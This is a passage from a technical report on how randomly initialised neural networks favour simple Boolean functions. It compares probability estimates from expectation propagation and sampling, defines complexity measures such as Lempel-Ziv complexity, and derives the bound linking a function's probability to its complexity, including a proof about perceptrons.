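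For two zero-mean Gaussian outputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the exact probability that both are positive is 0.428. EP starts with $y_1$, which is positive with probability 0.5 and, given that it is positive, has mean 0.80 and variance 0.36. This gives $y_2$ mean 0.72 and variance 0.48, and EP's Gaussian approximation makes it positive with probability 0.849. The estimate is therefore 0.424 after one pass. At convergence it is 0.415, which is 3% too low because the two conditions are almost the same and EP partly counts them twice. For each labelling with opposite signs, EP gives 0.0720, compared with the exact value of 0.0718. The estimates for all four labellings add up to 0.975 instead of 1.

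These errors can become large. Cunningham and colleagues compared EP with careful numerical integration and found it highly accurate for rectangular regions, which include orthants. It was sometimes badly wrong for regions with slanted sides, and they then constructed rectangular regions where it also failed.

### What the probit changes

Using the probit curve is the same as adding independent normal noise of variance 1 to every output, because $\Phi(y)$ is the probability that $y$ plus a standard normal number is positive. The effect of this noise depends on the size of the outputs, which a hard threshold ignores. In the two-layer ReLU network on seven bits coded as 0 and 1, with $\sigma_w = \sigma_b = 1$, the kernel gives outputs a variance between 1.75 and 2, so the noise is far from negligible. In the three-input example, with output variance 2, it lowers the correlation from 0.9 to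 0.6. The probability of each constant labelling drops from 0.392 to 0.279, and that of each mixed one doubles to 0.074. With $\sigma_w=\sigma_b=10$, the output variance is above 250,000 and the noise has no visible effect.

### Checking the estimates against counts

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the normal approximation on ten 784-pixel images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Ten images have 1,024 possible labellings, few enough to count how often each one appears. They sampled $10^7$ random networks with two hidden layers of 784 ReLU units, took as many samples from the corresponding normal distribution, and compared the labelling frequencies. The two sets of frequencies agreed very closely, although the plot left out labellings that appeared in only one of the two samples.

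They then compared the Laplace and EP estimates with the network's counts on ten images, and both correlated with the counts. On 1,000 inputs, where counting is impossible, the log-likelihoods from the two approximations differed by less than about 10%. This measures how well the approximations agree with each other, and 10% is a loose standard. If a log-likelihood is −300, a 10% difference is 30, which is a factor of about $10^{13}$ in the probability.

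The 2018 paper also noted that EP seemed to overestimate probabilities. Two years later, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported the opposite. They returned to the seven-bit network with two layers of 40 units, where they could check EP directly. For each of several target functions, they fixed the outputs on 32 of the 128 inputs, drew $10^{10}$ sets of weights, and kept the networks that fitted, which gives the correct posterior up to sampling error. EP came close for the simplest targets but gave values far too low for more complex ones. For the most complex targets, no function appeared more than once in the whole sample.

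The probit may explain the reversal. The 2018 check used it with $\sigma_w=\sigma_b=1$, where the added noise shifts probability from common labellings to rare ones, so most labellings would look too probable. The 2020 calculation used the hard threshold. The probit's noise would also explain why, in the 2018 paper's comparison with trained Boolean networks, the normal approximation did much worse with standard deviations of 1 than with 10, although the prior of a ReLU network hardly depends on that choice. However, when Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues replaced the threshold with a probit on 100 labellings of MNIST images, the log-probabilities changed by only 0.013% on average. Nobody seems to have tried the same replacement on the Boolean network, where counting could show whether the probit is responsible.

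For larger problems they corrected EP by rescaling its estimates, by a factor of 3.59 for a fully connected network on MNIST, 97 for a small dataset of radar signals, and 115,000 for a recurrent network that classified film reviews. They described the error as roughly a power law, which means that EP's estimates plotted against the true probabilities on logarithmic axes fall roughly on a straight line with the wrong slope. Such an error keeps functions in the right order but stretches or compresses the gaps between their log probabilities. EP is therefore reasonable for finding out which of two functions is more probable, but it gives a poor measure of how steeply probability falls with complexity.

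### Networks of finite width

The experiments use layers of 40 units, which is not close to the infinite-width limit. Lee and colleagues describe exactly what changes at finite width. If the weights are normal, the network's outputs are still jointly normal once the values of the last hidden layer are fixed. Those values differ from one draw to the next, so the kernel is random, with a variance that shrinks in proportion to 1/width. For a ReLU layer with normal inputs and no bias terms, the relative spread of a diagonal entry is $\sqrt{5/N}$, which is 35% for 40 units and 8% for the 784 units of the MNIST test. Part of this variation has no effect, because a change of scale common to all inputs does not change the sign of any output, but the correlations vary too.

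A narrow last hidden layer also rules out most functions for any one draw of the hidden weights. With 40 units in that layer, the output unit is a perceptron with 40 inputs and a bias term. Thomas Cover's 1965 formula for counting the ways a perceptron can separate a set of points implies that, with the hidden weights fixed, the output unit can produce at most about 2 in every 100,000 of the $2^{128}$ functions, whatever its own weights. In the infinite-width limit with bias terms, the kernel gives every function a positive probability. A rare function's true probability in a 40-unit network is an average over many hidden layers that give it zero probability and a few that make it relatively likely, so an estimate from the single average kernel could easily be wrong.

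The evidence for the normal approximation is reassuring for common functions. In the $10^{10}$-draw experiment, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues also sampled from the approximation using squared-error loss, which allows an exact calculation without EP. Those probabilities correlated reasonably well with the direct counts, so at a width of 40 most of the error came from EP. This comparison covers only functions frequent enough to count, so it provides little evidence about the far tail.

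Matthews and colleagues found that the distance between random ReLU networks and their normal limit decreased with width and increased with the number of layers. A network with three layers of 50 units agreed with the limit to within one nat, a factor of about 2.7, on the probability of a four-point dataset. The network and the limit also made similar predictions on five of six small regression problems. On the sixth, which concerned the resistance of yacht hulls, the network predicted clearly better.

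### Choosing a method

Counting is the best method wherever it works, which with $10^{10}$ draws means for functions with a probability above about $10^{-8}$. The approximations are for estimating the probability of a single function below that limit, such as a complicated target whose prior probability one wants to compare with that of a simple target.

Numerical integration deserves more use than it has had in this literature for estimating probabilities too small to count. Alan Genz's method, which Cunningham and colleagues treat as the state of the art, handles the outputs one at a time. It calculates the probability that the first output has the right sign, draws a value with that sign, works out the distribution of the next output given the values so far, and repeats. The product of the 128 probabilities, averaged over many runs, is an unbiased estimate and needs no probit. The method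 takes more computation than EP, and its estimates can vary widely between runs when the probability is tiny. Both methods are easy to test on functions common enough to count, and on the kernel with all correlations equal to 1/2, where the exact probabilities are known and go down to $10^{-40}$.

All of this still depends on infinite width. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* cites that as a reason to doubt conclusions about practical networks, and instead uses Wang–Landau sampling, a kind of random walk, on finite networks with weights of ±1. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) uses large width to estimate a different quantity, the average output of a random fully connected network, and its guarantees hold only at initialization.

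In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume of the neighbourhood of similarly behaving networks around a large trained network, without any assumption about width. They start from the trained weights, move in a random direction until the network's behaviour has changed by a set amount, and record the distance $r$. With $n$ parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$. A few very flat directions dominate that average and random sampling almost never hits them, so the plain estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They therefore sample flat directions more often and correct for this. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance of drawing a network that behaves almost identically is 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

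For a Boolean function, the same estimator would measure only the region around one setting of the weights. $P(f)$ is the total over all such regions, including those around the roughly $10^{95}$ relabelled copies of that setting, so the estimate could be far below $P(f)$.

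## Measuring how simple a Boolean function is

Sampling and the normal approximation assign probabilities to functions, but testing whether the probable functions are also simple requires a measure of simplicity. The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print the function's truth table. No general method can compute it, because that would require determining which programs halt.

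*Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* (Dingle, Camargo and Louis, 2018) points out another problem, that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal computer. Theory guarantees only that any two universal computers give values within a constant of each other. That constant is negligible for very long strings, but for a 128-bit truth table it could be as large as the complexity itself. The paper uses a compression measure instead, because such measures have behaved like Kolmogorov complexity in comparing DNA, detecting plagiarism and clustering music. This justification is empirical, so it helps to know exactly what the substitutes measure.

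### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Most sampling experiments use a version of a measure that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It is based on the idea that a string compresses well if most of it repeats what came before. The algorithm goes through the string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, each made up of the longest stretch that has already appeared plus the next symbol. The earlier copy may overlap the phrase, so a single phrase can continue a repeating pattern for any length.

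Let $N(x)$ be the number of phrases in the string $x$, $|x|$ its length and $x^R$ the same string backwards. Then

$$K_{LZ}(x) = \log_2|x| \cdot \frac{N(x) + N(x^R)}{2}$$

except that a string of all zeros or all ones gets the value $\log_2|x|$. For the truth table of a function of $n$ bits, $\log_2|x|$ is simply $n$. A pointer to the place where a copy starts takes about that many bits, which makes the product a rough length for the compressed string. Reading in both directions makes the scale finer, with steps of 3.5 instead of 7 for seven inputs.

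Here is the calculation for three functions of three bits:

| Truth table | Rule | Phrases forwards | Phrases backwards | LZ complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00000000 | always 0 | 0 · 0000000 | 0 · 0000000 | 3 (special value) |
| 01010101 | copy the last bit | 0 · 1 · 010101 | 1 · 0 · 101010 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| 01101001 | parity: 1 if the number of ones is odd | 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1 | 1 · 0 · 01 · 011 · 0 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

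When parity is read forwards, the first two phrases are 0 and 1, which leaves 101001. The next phrase is 10, because 1 has appeared before and 10 has not. That leaves 1001, where the next phrase is 100, because 10 has appeared and 100 has not. The remaining 1 has appeared before, but the string ends before a new symbol can complete the phrase.

All the strings in the table end with an unfinished phrase of this kind, and the values 9 and 15 include it. Without it they would be 6 and 12, while the constant string would keep its special value of 3. Dingle and colleagues must count it too, since they report that a constant string has two phrases. They introduced the special value because describing a constant string requires little more than its length, which takes $\log_2|x|$ bits, and two phrases would give twice that. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) leaves constant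 strings at two phrases, so its scale for 128 bits starts at 14 instead of 7.

An eight-bit truth table is too short for the measure to work well. No eight-bit string has more than five phrases, so parity gets the highest possible value even though it follows a very short rule. With seven inputs, parity's truth table has longer repeats and splits into 13 phrases, for an LZ complexity of 91. The highest value that Mingard, Rees and colleagues found among $10^8$ random truth tables of that length was 179, or about 25.5 phrases. Any 128-bit string can be written in 128 bits, so values like 179 are not literal bit counts. Mingard, Rees and colleagues acknowledge that the measure stretches the top of the range, but argue that this hardly matters because they are interested in lower values.

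### Other measures

The entropy of a function depends only on the fraction $p$ of inputs that it maps to 1. It equals $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a balanced one.

Boolean expression complexity is the number of operations in a small formula for the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues found this formula with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which looks for the smallest OR of ANDs. Mingard, Rees and colleagues also looked for the smallest AND of ORs and used whichever formula was smaller.

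Several other measures depend on how the output changes when input bits flip. The sensitivity of a function at one input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output, and the average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. For functions of seven bits, average sensitivity ranges from 0 to 7 and is about 3.5 for a random function. The critical sample ratio is the fraction of inputs at which at least one single-bit flip changes the output. It comes from work on images, where researchers estimate it by sampling inputs and searching within a small distance of each for a different output.

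Leonardo Franco and Martin Anthony designed generalization complexity in 2004 to measure how hard a function is to learn. It is the fraction of single-bit flips that change the output, which equals the average sensitivity divided by $n$, plus the same fraction for two-bit flips, three-bit flips, and so on. Valle Pérez and colleagues kept only the one-bit and two-bit terms.

The table applies these definitions to five functions of seven bits. The operations are the ANDs, ORs and NOTs in each function's smallest formula written as an OR of ANDs.

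| Function | LZ | Entropy | Operations | Average sensitivity | Critical sample ratio | Generalization complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only if all bits are 1 | 17.5 | 0.07 | 6 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Copy the last bit | 21 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Copy the fourth bit | 28 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Parity | 91 | 1 | 671 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

### How closely the measures agree

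Valle Pérez and colleagues drew $10^8$ samples from their network with seven Boolean inputs and plotted five complexity measures of the resulting functions against one another: LZ complexity, entropy, Boolean expression complexity, generalization complexity and critical sample ratio. All five correlated, though they differed in which regularities they captured.

Part of this agreement follows from arithmetic. If a function outputs 1 on only $t$ of the 128 inputs, an OR of at most $t$ ANDs can express it, its average sensitivity is at most $14t/128$, and its critical sample ratio is at most $8t/128$. A very unbalanced function is therefore simple by every measure, and random networks produce many unbalanced functions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues used the link between low entropy and short expressions to show that a perceptron's bias toward unbalanced functions is also a bias toward simple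 ones.

Boolean functions with low entropy also have low LZ complexity, but so do many functions with high entropy. Entropy can't distinguish simple from complex functions among balanced ones, which all have entropy 1. Valle Pérez and colleagues tested whether this matters for learning by training a network with two hidden layers of 20 units on targets that all had entropy 1. The error on the full set of inputs still varied a great deal, and it rose with both the target's LZ complexity and its generalization complexity.

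### How each measure goes wrong

LZ complexity depends on the order in which the truth table lists the inputs. A function that copies the first or last of seven bits has an LZ complexity of 21, but one that copies any of the five bits in between has 28. These seven functions differ only in how the input bits are labeled, and a randomly initialized network computes each with equal probability. Other orderings can distort the measure much more. If the inputs on which any balanced function gives 0 are listed before those on which it gives 1, its string becomes 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which has an LZ complexity of 21.

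Mingard, Rees and colleagues answer that specifying such a listing would itself take many bits, while numerical order takes almost none. This reply is sound for contrived listings, but it doesn't remove the difference between 21 and 28, which is small on a scale that reaches 179 but large among the simplest functions. Other models have no natural string to start from. *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks*, a 2026 study, first associates a string with each model and then measures its LZ complexity.

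Repetition is the only regularity that lowers LZ complexity. The digits of π come from a short program but contain no unusual repeats, so their LZ complexity is close to that of random digits. LZ complexity therefore errs mainly by overestimating how complex a string is. A string with few phrases has a short description, which is the list of its phrases, but a string with many phrases may have a short description of another kind. Dingle and colleagues' theory requires that a system not produce many such pseudorandom outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues called this the least understood of the theory's conditions. Their evidence that networks meet it is that they found no function with both a high probability and a high LZ complexity.

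LZ complexity also gives some structured functions scores as high as those of random ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew target functions from random networks, so even the most complex targets were unlikely to be fully random. Networks generalized better than guessing on these targets, even at the maximum LZ complexity, but did the same as guessing or worse on truly random targets. The networks were therefore exploiting some structure that the phrase count does not measure.

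Entropy depends only on the number of ones. The string 0101… has entropy 1, the same as a typical random string, though it only copies an input bit. The critical sample ratio of this function is also 1, its maximum, because flipping the copied bit changes the output at every input. Parity has the same ratio, but average sensitivity separates the two functions, with a value of 1 for the copied bit and 7 for parity.

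Parity is the hardest case because one short sentence describes it, yet flipping any bit changes its output, which gives it the highest possible average sensitivity. The length of its formula depends heavily on which operations are allowed. An OR of ANDs needs 64 terms of seven bits each, more than for any other seven-bit function except parity's negation, but six operations are enough if the formula may also use exclusive-or. Generalization complexity gives parity a total of 1, about the same as a random function, because flipping two bits never changes the output and the second term is therefore zero. The parity of only five of the seven bits scores higher, at 1.19.

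Another measure is the Fourier degree. Any Boolean function can be written as a weighted sum of products of its input bits, coded as −1 and +1, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product it needs. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) combines it with total influence, another name for average sensitivity. Degree alone can change greatly when the function barely changes. The function that gives 1 only if all seven bits are 1 differs from "always 0" in one entry of the truth table, but it has degree 7, the same as parity.

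### Choosing a measure

For seven or more inputs, a reasonable choice is to report the LZ complexity of the truth table, with inputs in numerical order, alongside average sensitivity, and to use entropy as a control for class imbalance. LZ complexity detects repetition in the truth table, and average sensitivity does not depend on the order of its rows. With four or five inputs, the truth table is too short for LZ complexity, and expression size is a better measure to report with average sensitivity.

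Average sensitivity should not be the only measure of simplicity, because a random network's bias towards low values follows almost directly from its kernel. In the wide two-layer ReLU network without bias terms from the previous section, two inputs that differ in one bit get different outputs about 21% of the time. With seven input bits, the expected average sensitivity is therefore about 1.45, compared with 3.5 for a random function. LZ complexity is not so directly tied to the kernel, so a bias towards low LZ complexity is better evidence of a general bias towards functions with short descriptions.

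A first check on a result is to reorder the input bits. This does not change the network's probabilities, so any change in the plot comes from the complexity measure. Taking each function's lowest LZ complexity over all 5,040 orders removes the dependence on bit order.

It is also useful to repeat the analysis with a different type of measure and compare the shapes of the results rather than the numbers. Mingard, Rees and colleagues did this for tanh networks with small and large initial weights. Under LZ complexity, entropy and Boolean expression complexity, the network with large weights was much closer to drawing functions uniformly at random, so its weaker preference for simple functions does not depend on which of these measures is used. The rate at which probability falls with complexity varies with the measure. Dingle and colleagues found the same pattern under several measures in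 other systems, but with different constants each time, so a slope fitted with LZ complexity is a poor guide to the slope in true bits.

Comparing two measures over all possible truth tables requires more care because nearly all truth tables are complex. The study of recurrent networks computed Fourier degree and total influence for every function of five bits, then drew 2,000 functions that roughly matched the overall distribution. The networks performed much as they did on functions drawn uniformly, as expected, since a uniform sample also roughly matches that distribution. At six bits there are $2^{64}$ functions, too many to compute the measures for each one.

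Erturk and colleagues instead sampled strings evenly across the levels of one complexity measure, scored them with another, then swapped the measures and repeated the process. To reach simple strings that random drawing would never find, they ran linked random walks through the set of strings, each flipping one bit at a time and never exceeding its own complexity limit. Two measures are nearly interchangeable if most strings that are simple under either one are also simple under the other. For strings of 200 bits, LZ complexity passed this test against context tree weighting, which scores a string by how well a mixture of statistical models predicts each bit from the bits before it. It did worse against the block decomposition method, which adds up precomputed complexities of 12-bit pieces. Many strings with low LZ complexity scored high on that method, while far fewer strings that scored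 low on it had high LZ complexity.

In the same experiment, flipping one bit of a random 200-bit string changed its LZ complexity by 3.0 on average, but by 7.8, or about one phrase, when all levels were weighted equally. A one-phrase difference between two functions is therefore too small to be meaningful, since a single truth-table entry may be responsible for it.

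## Plotting probability against complexity

Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted each function's estimated probability against its LZ complexity for their seven-bit network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, using $10^8$ draws of uniformly distributed weights. Every function with a high probability had a low complexity. The largest $P(f)$ at each complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, which looks like a straight line when the probability axis is logarithmic. The remaining functions are scattered below that line.

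Valle Pérez and colleagues left functions that appeared only once out of the plot. If Zipf's law holds, the plotted functions account for only 16% of the draws.

### The bound on probability

The line along the top of the points has the form

$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the LZ complexity of the function, or another computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network and the complexity measure but not on the function.

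Dingle and colleagues derived the bound in 2018 for simple rules that turn many inputs into far fewer outputs. For a network, the inputs are weight settings and the outputs are functions. Suppose the weights take finitely many values, as they do on a computer. A short program can go through every setting, work out which function it gives, and list all the functions with their probabilities. Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, a standard method, then gives each function $f$ with probability $P(f)$ a codeword of about $1-\log_2 P(f)$ bits, so more probable functions get shorter codewords. A function with probability 1/1,024, for example, gets 11 bits. The program and the codeword together determine $f$, so the shortest description of $f$ can't be longer than the two combined. Therefore $K(f) \le -\log_2 P(f)$ plus a constant, or $P(f) \le 2^{-K(f)+\text{constant}}$. Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with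 a computable measure introduces the factor $a$.

The constant includes the length of a program that evaluates a network on every input. This program takes several hundred characters, or a few thousand bits, while the truth table of a seven-input function takes only 128 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that the description of the network grows only logarithmically with the number of inputs, so it becomes negligible for large $n$. For seven inputs, the support for the bound is therefore empirical. Dingle and colleagues conjecture that the bound holds well outside the range where they can prove it, because it worked in several small systems.

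The bound does not imply that a network is biased. If all $2^{128}$ functions were equally likely, every point would still lie on or below a line that falls to $2^{-128}$ at the highest complexity. A map can also be strongly biased without giving simple outputs higher probability. Dingle and colleagues built one by filling a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplying it by strings of 32 bits, and thresholding the results. Over half of the inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but an output's probability had no relation to its complexity. The proof assumes a simple map, but this map includes the matrix, which takes 1,024 bits to describe. When they built the matrix by repeatedly shifting a single simple row, simplicity bias appeared.

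The map from a neural network's weights to the function it computes takes the weights as inputs, so only the architecture is part of the map. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore expected networks to favour simple functions, but they still had to sample networks to check. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) treats which systems show simplicity bias as an open question.

### Setting the slope

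Dingle and colleagues estimate the slope $a$ without any sampling. They expect the bound to fall to about the average probability, $1/N_O$, at the highest complexity, where $N_O$ is the number of possible outputs. Setting $b=0$ and solving $2^{-aK_{\max}} = 1/N_O$ gives

$$a \approx \frac{\log_2 N_O}{K_{\max}}$$

For seven bits, $\log_2 N_O$ is 128 and the highest observed LZ complexity is 179, which gives $a \approx 128/179 \approx 0.72$. One more phrase in the truth table adds 7 to the LZ complexity and lowers the limit by a factor of about 32.

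| Function of seven bits | LZ complexity | Limit on $P(f)$ if $a = 0.715$ and $b = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 7 | 0.03 |
| Copy the last bit | 21 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Copy the fourth bit | 28 | $9 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Parity | 91 | $3 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| Most complex table found | 179 | $3 \times 10^{-39}$ |

These limits are only rough, since the two copying functions are equally probable but have limits that differ by a factor of 32.

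The default of $b=0$ can also be badly wrong. Take a very wide network with two hidden ReLU layers, inputs coded as 0 and 1, and $\sigma_w=\sigma_b=1$. The kernel gives every pair of outputs a correlation of about 0.95 or more, so the two constant functions each have a probability above a quarter, more than eight times the limit in the table. For the line to lie above them, $b$ must be at least 3. Dingle and colleagues usually set $b$ from data, by passing the line through the most probable output at the most common complexity. Across models of RNA folding, biological clocks, finance and plant growth, their slopes ranged from 0.13 to 0.60, and the fitted intercepts raised the line by a factor of up to 20 or lowered it by a factor of up to 9. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) repeats the view that a little sampling is enough to fit both constants.

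*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) rescales LZ complexity so that the simplest output scores 0 and the most complex scores $\log_2 N_O$. On this scale, the predicted slope is exactly 1 and the upper limit on a constant function's probability is 1, which is no constraint, but rescaling does not make the line straight.

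A slope of 0.72 describes the whole scale, but a line fitted only to the common functions that sampling reaches should be less steep. Mingard, Rees and colleagues estimated a drop of 38 orders of magnitude for a tanh network, which matches the formula. That figure is the drop in the average $P(f)$ at each complexity, and many of the functions they counted lay well above the average. At the lowest complexity, the only functions are the two constant ones, which are equally probable, so the largest $P(f)$ starts equal to the average and then falls more slowly.

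### Simple functions with low probability

The bound implies that a probable function must have a short description, but it doesn't imply the converse. The converse does hold for a universal computer fed random bits, because a shortest program of $K$ bits comes up by chance with probability $2^{-K}$. It need not hold for a neural network. Parity has a short program, but random initialization samples weights rather than programs, and the weight settings that compute parity may be extremely rare.

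Parity falls far below the line if its complexity is measured by the length of its rule. It is less of an exception on the LZ scale, where its score of 91 already implies a tiny probability. A clearer exception is the five-bit function that tests whether the last two bits are equal. It never appeared in the sample of Mingard, Rees and colleagues, although its LZ complexity is 20, the same as that of copying the fourth bit. They classed it as a simple function that the network has difficulty producing.

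This is probably because a random network tends to give similar inputs the same output, so functions that often give similar inputs different outputs are unlikely, even if their rules are short. Of the 80 pairs of five-bit inputs that differ in one bit, the two inputs get different outputs in 16 pairs when the function copies a bit, in 32 when it tests two bits for equality, and in all 80 when it computes parity.

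Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis describe a similar case for a perceptron with seven inputs. One function gives 1 only on 1000000 and 0100000, and another only on 1000000 and 0111111. The two have similar complexity, but the second is much less probable. The input 0111111 shares ones with many other inputs, so its weighted sum is correlated with theirs, and the perceptron seldom gives it a different output from all of them.

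They also worked out how much probability such functions can have in total. One can describe any weight setting by naming the function it computes and then giving its position in the list of all settings that compute that function. If the function is simple and the list is short, this description is short, so every setting that gives the function must itself be unusually simple. But few strings are simple, since at most about one in $2^\delta$ can be shortened by $\delta$ bits. It follows that all the functions at least $\Delta$ bits below the line have a combined probability of at most about

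$$2^{-\Delta+1}$$

Functions a thousand times less probable than the line's value ($\Delta = 10$) have a total probability of at most about 0.2%. For functions a million times less probable ($\Delta = 20$), the limit is about 1 in 500,000. These limits hold up to a constant factor that the theory doesn't determine, and continuous weights must be rounded to a grid for the argument to apply.

Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis tested the argument on a seven-input perceptron with 3-bit weights and a 3-bit bias by enumerating all $2^{24}$ settings. Functions further below the line did come from simpler settings. Accounting for the complexity of the weights improved the predicted probabilities less than it did for an RNA-folding map and a simple automaton. They also found that the total for the network with two hidden layers of 40 units fell with distance from the line roughly as predicted.

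A random initialization therefore usually gives a function fairly close to the line on a logarithmic scale. A great many functions lie far below the line, and a function picked uniformly from all functions would probably be one of them.

### Checking that the trend is real

$P(f)$ is the probability of a single function and does not depend on how many others share its complexity, so the slope does not arise because there are vastly more complex functions than simple ones. If all functions were equally likely, the points would form a horizontal line. The larger number of complex functions tends to raise the highest points at the complex levels, against the trend, since the largest of many scattered values tends to be higher than the largest of a few.

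The downward slope would be guaranteed if the complexity measure came from a code built from $P(f)$ itself, because a method such as Shannon–Fano–Elias coding can give probable outcomes short codewords for any probability distribution. LZ complexity is defined independently of neural networks, so its agreement with $P(f)$ is a real finding. The random matrix map shows that the agreement can fail.

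To check whether the trend was specific to LZ complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues also plotted the same $10^8$ samples against entropy, Boolean expression complexity, generalization complexity and critical sample ratio. The plots looked similar. This is weaker evidence than four independent confirmations would be, because very unbalanced functions are simple by all of these measures. The next section deals with this class imbalance.

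Valle Pérez and colleagues also tried normal weight distributions with variances of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer, and 2.5, using samples of $10^7$ draws. The plots barely changed. This is a weak test for a ReLU network, because its prior hardly depends on the scale of its weights. Tanh networks provide a stronger test.

### The complexity distribution

The plot of $P(f)$ does not reveal whether a random network will usually compute a simple function. Each complex function is improbable, but there are so many of them that they might still account for most of the probability. To find out, one adds up the probabilities of all the functions at each complexity:

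$$P(K) = \sum_{f:\,K(f)=K} P(f)$$

The probability of drawing a function of a given complexity is much easier to estimate than $P(f)$. The experimenter measures the complexity of the function from every draw and records the fraction of draws at each complexity, so functions that appeared only once count too.

An ideal complexity measure, which gives the exact length of the shortest description, makes it easy to see what to expect. There are $2^K$ strings of $K$ bits, so roughly $2^K$ functions have a shortest description of that length. If each has a probability of about $c \cdot 2^{-K}$ for some constant $c$, then

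$$P(K) \approx 2^K \cdot c \cdot 2^{-K} = c$$

The two exponentials cancel, and every level of complexity is equally likely. With 128 levels, $c$ is about 1/128.

Zipf's law has the same form. If the functions are ranked from simplest to most complex, those of complexity $K$ have ranks of around $2^K$. A probability proportional to $2^{-K}$ is therefore proportional to one over the rank. The constant also matches, because under Zipf's law with $2^{128}$ functions, each doubling of the rank adds 1/128 of the total probability. Zipf's law alone does not imply that the common functions are simple, because it contains no measure of complexity.

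For a function chosen uniformly at random, Mingard, Rees and colleagues give the ideal distribution as

$$P(K) = 2^{K-K_{\max}-1}$$

With $K_{\max}=128$, half of all functions have the maximum complexity, a quarter are one bit simpler, and so on. A function chosen uniformly at random has about a one in a million chance of having a description at least 20 bits shorter than its truth table, compared with about 84% under a flat $P(K)$.

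Mingard, Rees and colleagues drew $10^8$ random initializations of a tanh network with seven inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 units, with a weight standard deviation of 1. The resulting $P(K)$ was nearly flat in LZ complexity. They report that a ReLU network gave a very similar distribution. When they instead drew $10^8$ truth tables uniformly at random, nearly all of them were highly complex. Under uniform sampling, the two constant functions together have a probability of $2 \times 2^{-128}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-39}$. A flat distribution over the roughly 50 possible LZ values would give the two constant functions about 2%.

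"Nearly flat" is a loose description. The vertical axis is logarithmic and covers dozens of orders of magnitude, so a tenfold difference between two levels looks small. The stretched upper end of the LZ scale also distorts the curve. For seven bits, the comparison with a uniform choice is partly extrapolated, because random truth tables are almost never simple. With four or five bits, Mingard, Rees and colleagues could score every function. The tanh network still gave far more weight to simple functions than a uniform choice does, although LZ complexity is a cruder measure on such short tables.

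A small change in either exponential upsets the balance between them. If $P(f)$ were proportional to $2^{-0.9K}$ instead of $2^{-K}$, the probabilities of individual functions would still cover more than 34 orders of magnitude, and a scatter plot would still show a strong preference for simple functions. But $P(K)$ would grow as $2^{0.1K}$, so the most complex level would be about 7,000 times as likely as the simplest, and half of all draws would land in the ten most complex levels. Raising the weight variance of a tanh network shifts $P(K)$ towards more complex functions, while adding layers to a ReLU network shifts it towards simpler ones.

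## Separating class imbalance from other kinds of simplicity

A function that gives nearly all inputs the same output is simple by every measure, so the trend in the probability–complexity plot could come entirely from a preference for unbalanced functions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues examined this possibility in the perceptron without a bias term, where the distribution of $t$, the number of the $2^n$ inputs that a function maps to 1, is known exactly.

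### The uniform distribution of t

For inputs coded as 0 and 1, Mingard and colleagues proved that

$$P(t) = 2^{-n} \quad \text{for } t = 0, 1, \ldots, 2^n - 1$$

Every count $t$ of inputs mapped to 1 is equally likely, except that $t = 2^n$ never occurs because the all-zeros input always gives 0. This holds for any continuous weight distribution that stays the same when the sign of any weight flips, even if the weights are neither normal nor independent.

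The proof splits the draw of the weights into magnitudes and signs. Fix the magnitudes $a_i = |w_i|$, and let $A$ be the set of positions whose weights are positive. Describe an input by the set $X$ of positions where it has a 1, and write $a(X)$ for the total magnitude of the weights in $X$. The perceptron's sum is then the total over the positions of $X$ that lie in $A$, minus the total over those that do not. Now let $X'$ be the set of positions that belong to exactly one of $X$ and $A$. A line of algebra gives

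$$w \cdot x = a(A) - a(X')$$

so the output is 1 exactly when $a(X') < a(A)$. As $X$ runs through all $2^n$ subsets, $X'$ also runs through all of them, once each. Therefore $t$ is the number of subsets whose total magnitude is smaller than that of $A$, which is the rank of $A$ when we order all subsets by their totals. With continuous weights no two totals tie, so the $2^n$ subsets take the ranks from 0 to $2^n - 1$, one each. Since all sign patterns are equally likely, $A$ is equally likely to be any subset, and so $t$ is uniform.

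For example, with magnitudes of 1, 2 and 4, the subset totals are the numbers 0 to 7. Weights of 1, −2 and 4 give $a(A) = 5$, and the perceptron does output 1 on five of the eight inputs. The result fails when subset totals tie. If two weights can only be −1 or +1, $t$ is 1 half of the time and never 2.

With two inputs, the theorem accounts for all the probabilities of the toy perceptron from the beginning of the report:

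| Positive weights | $t$ | Function if $w_1$ has the larger magnitude | Function if $w_2$ has the larger magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0000 | 0000 |
| Only the smaller | 1 | 0100 | 0010 |
| Only the larger | 2 | 0011 | 0101 |
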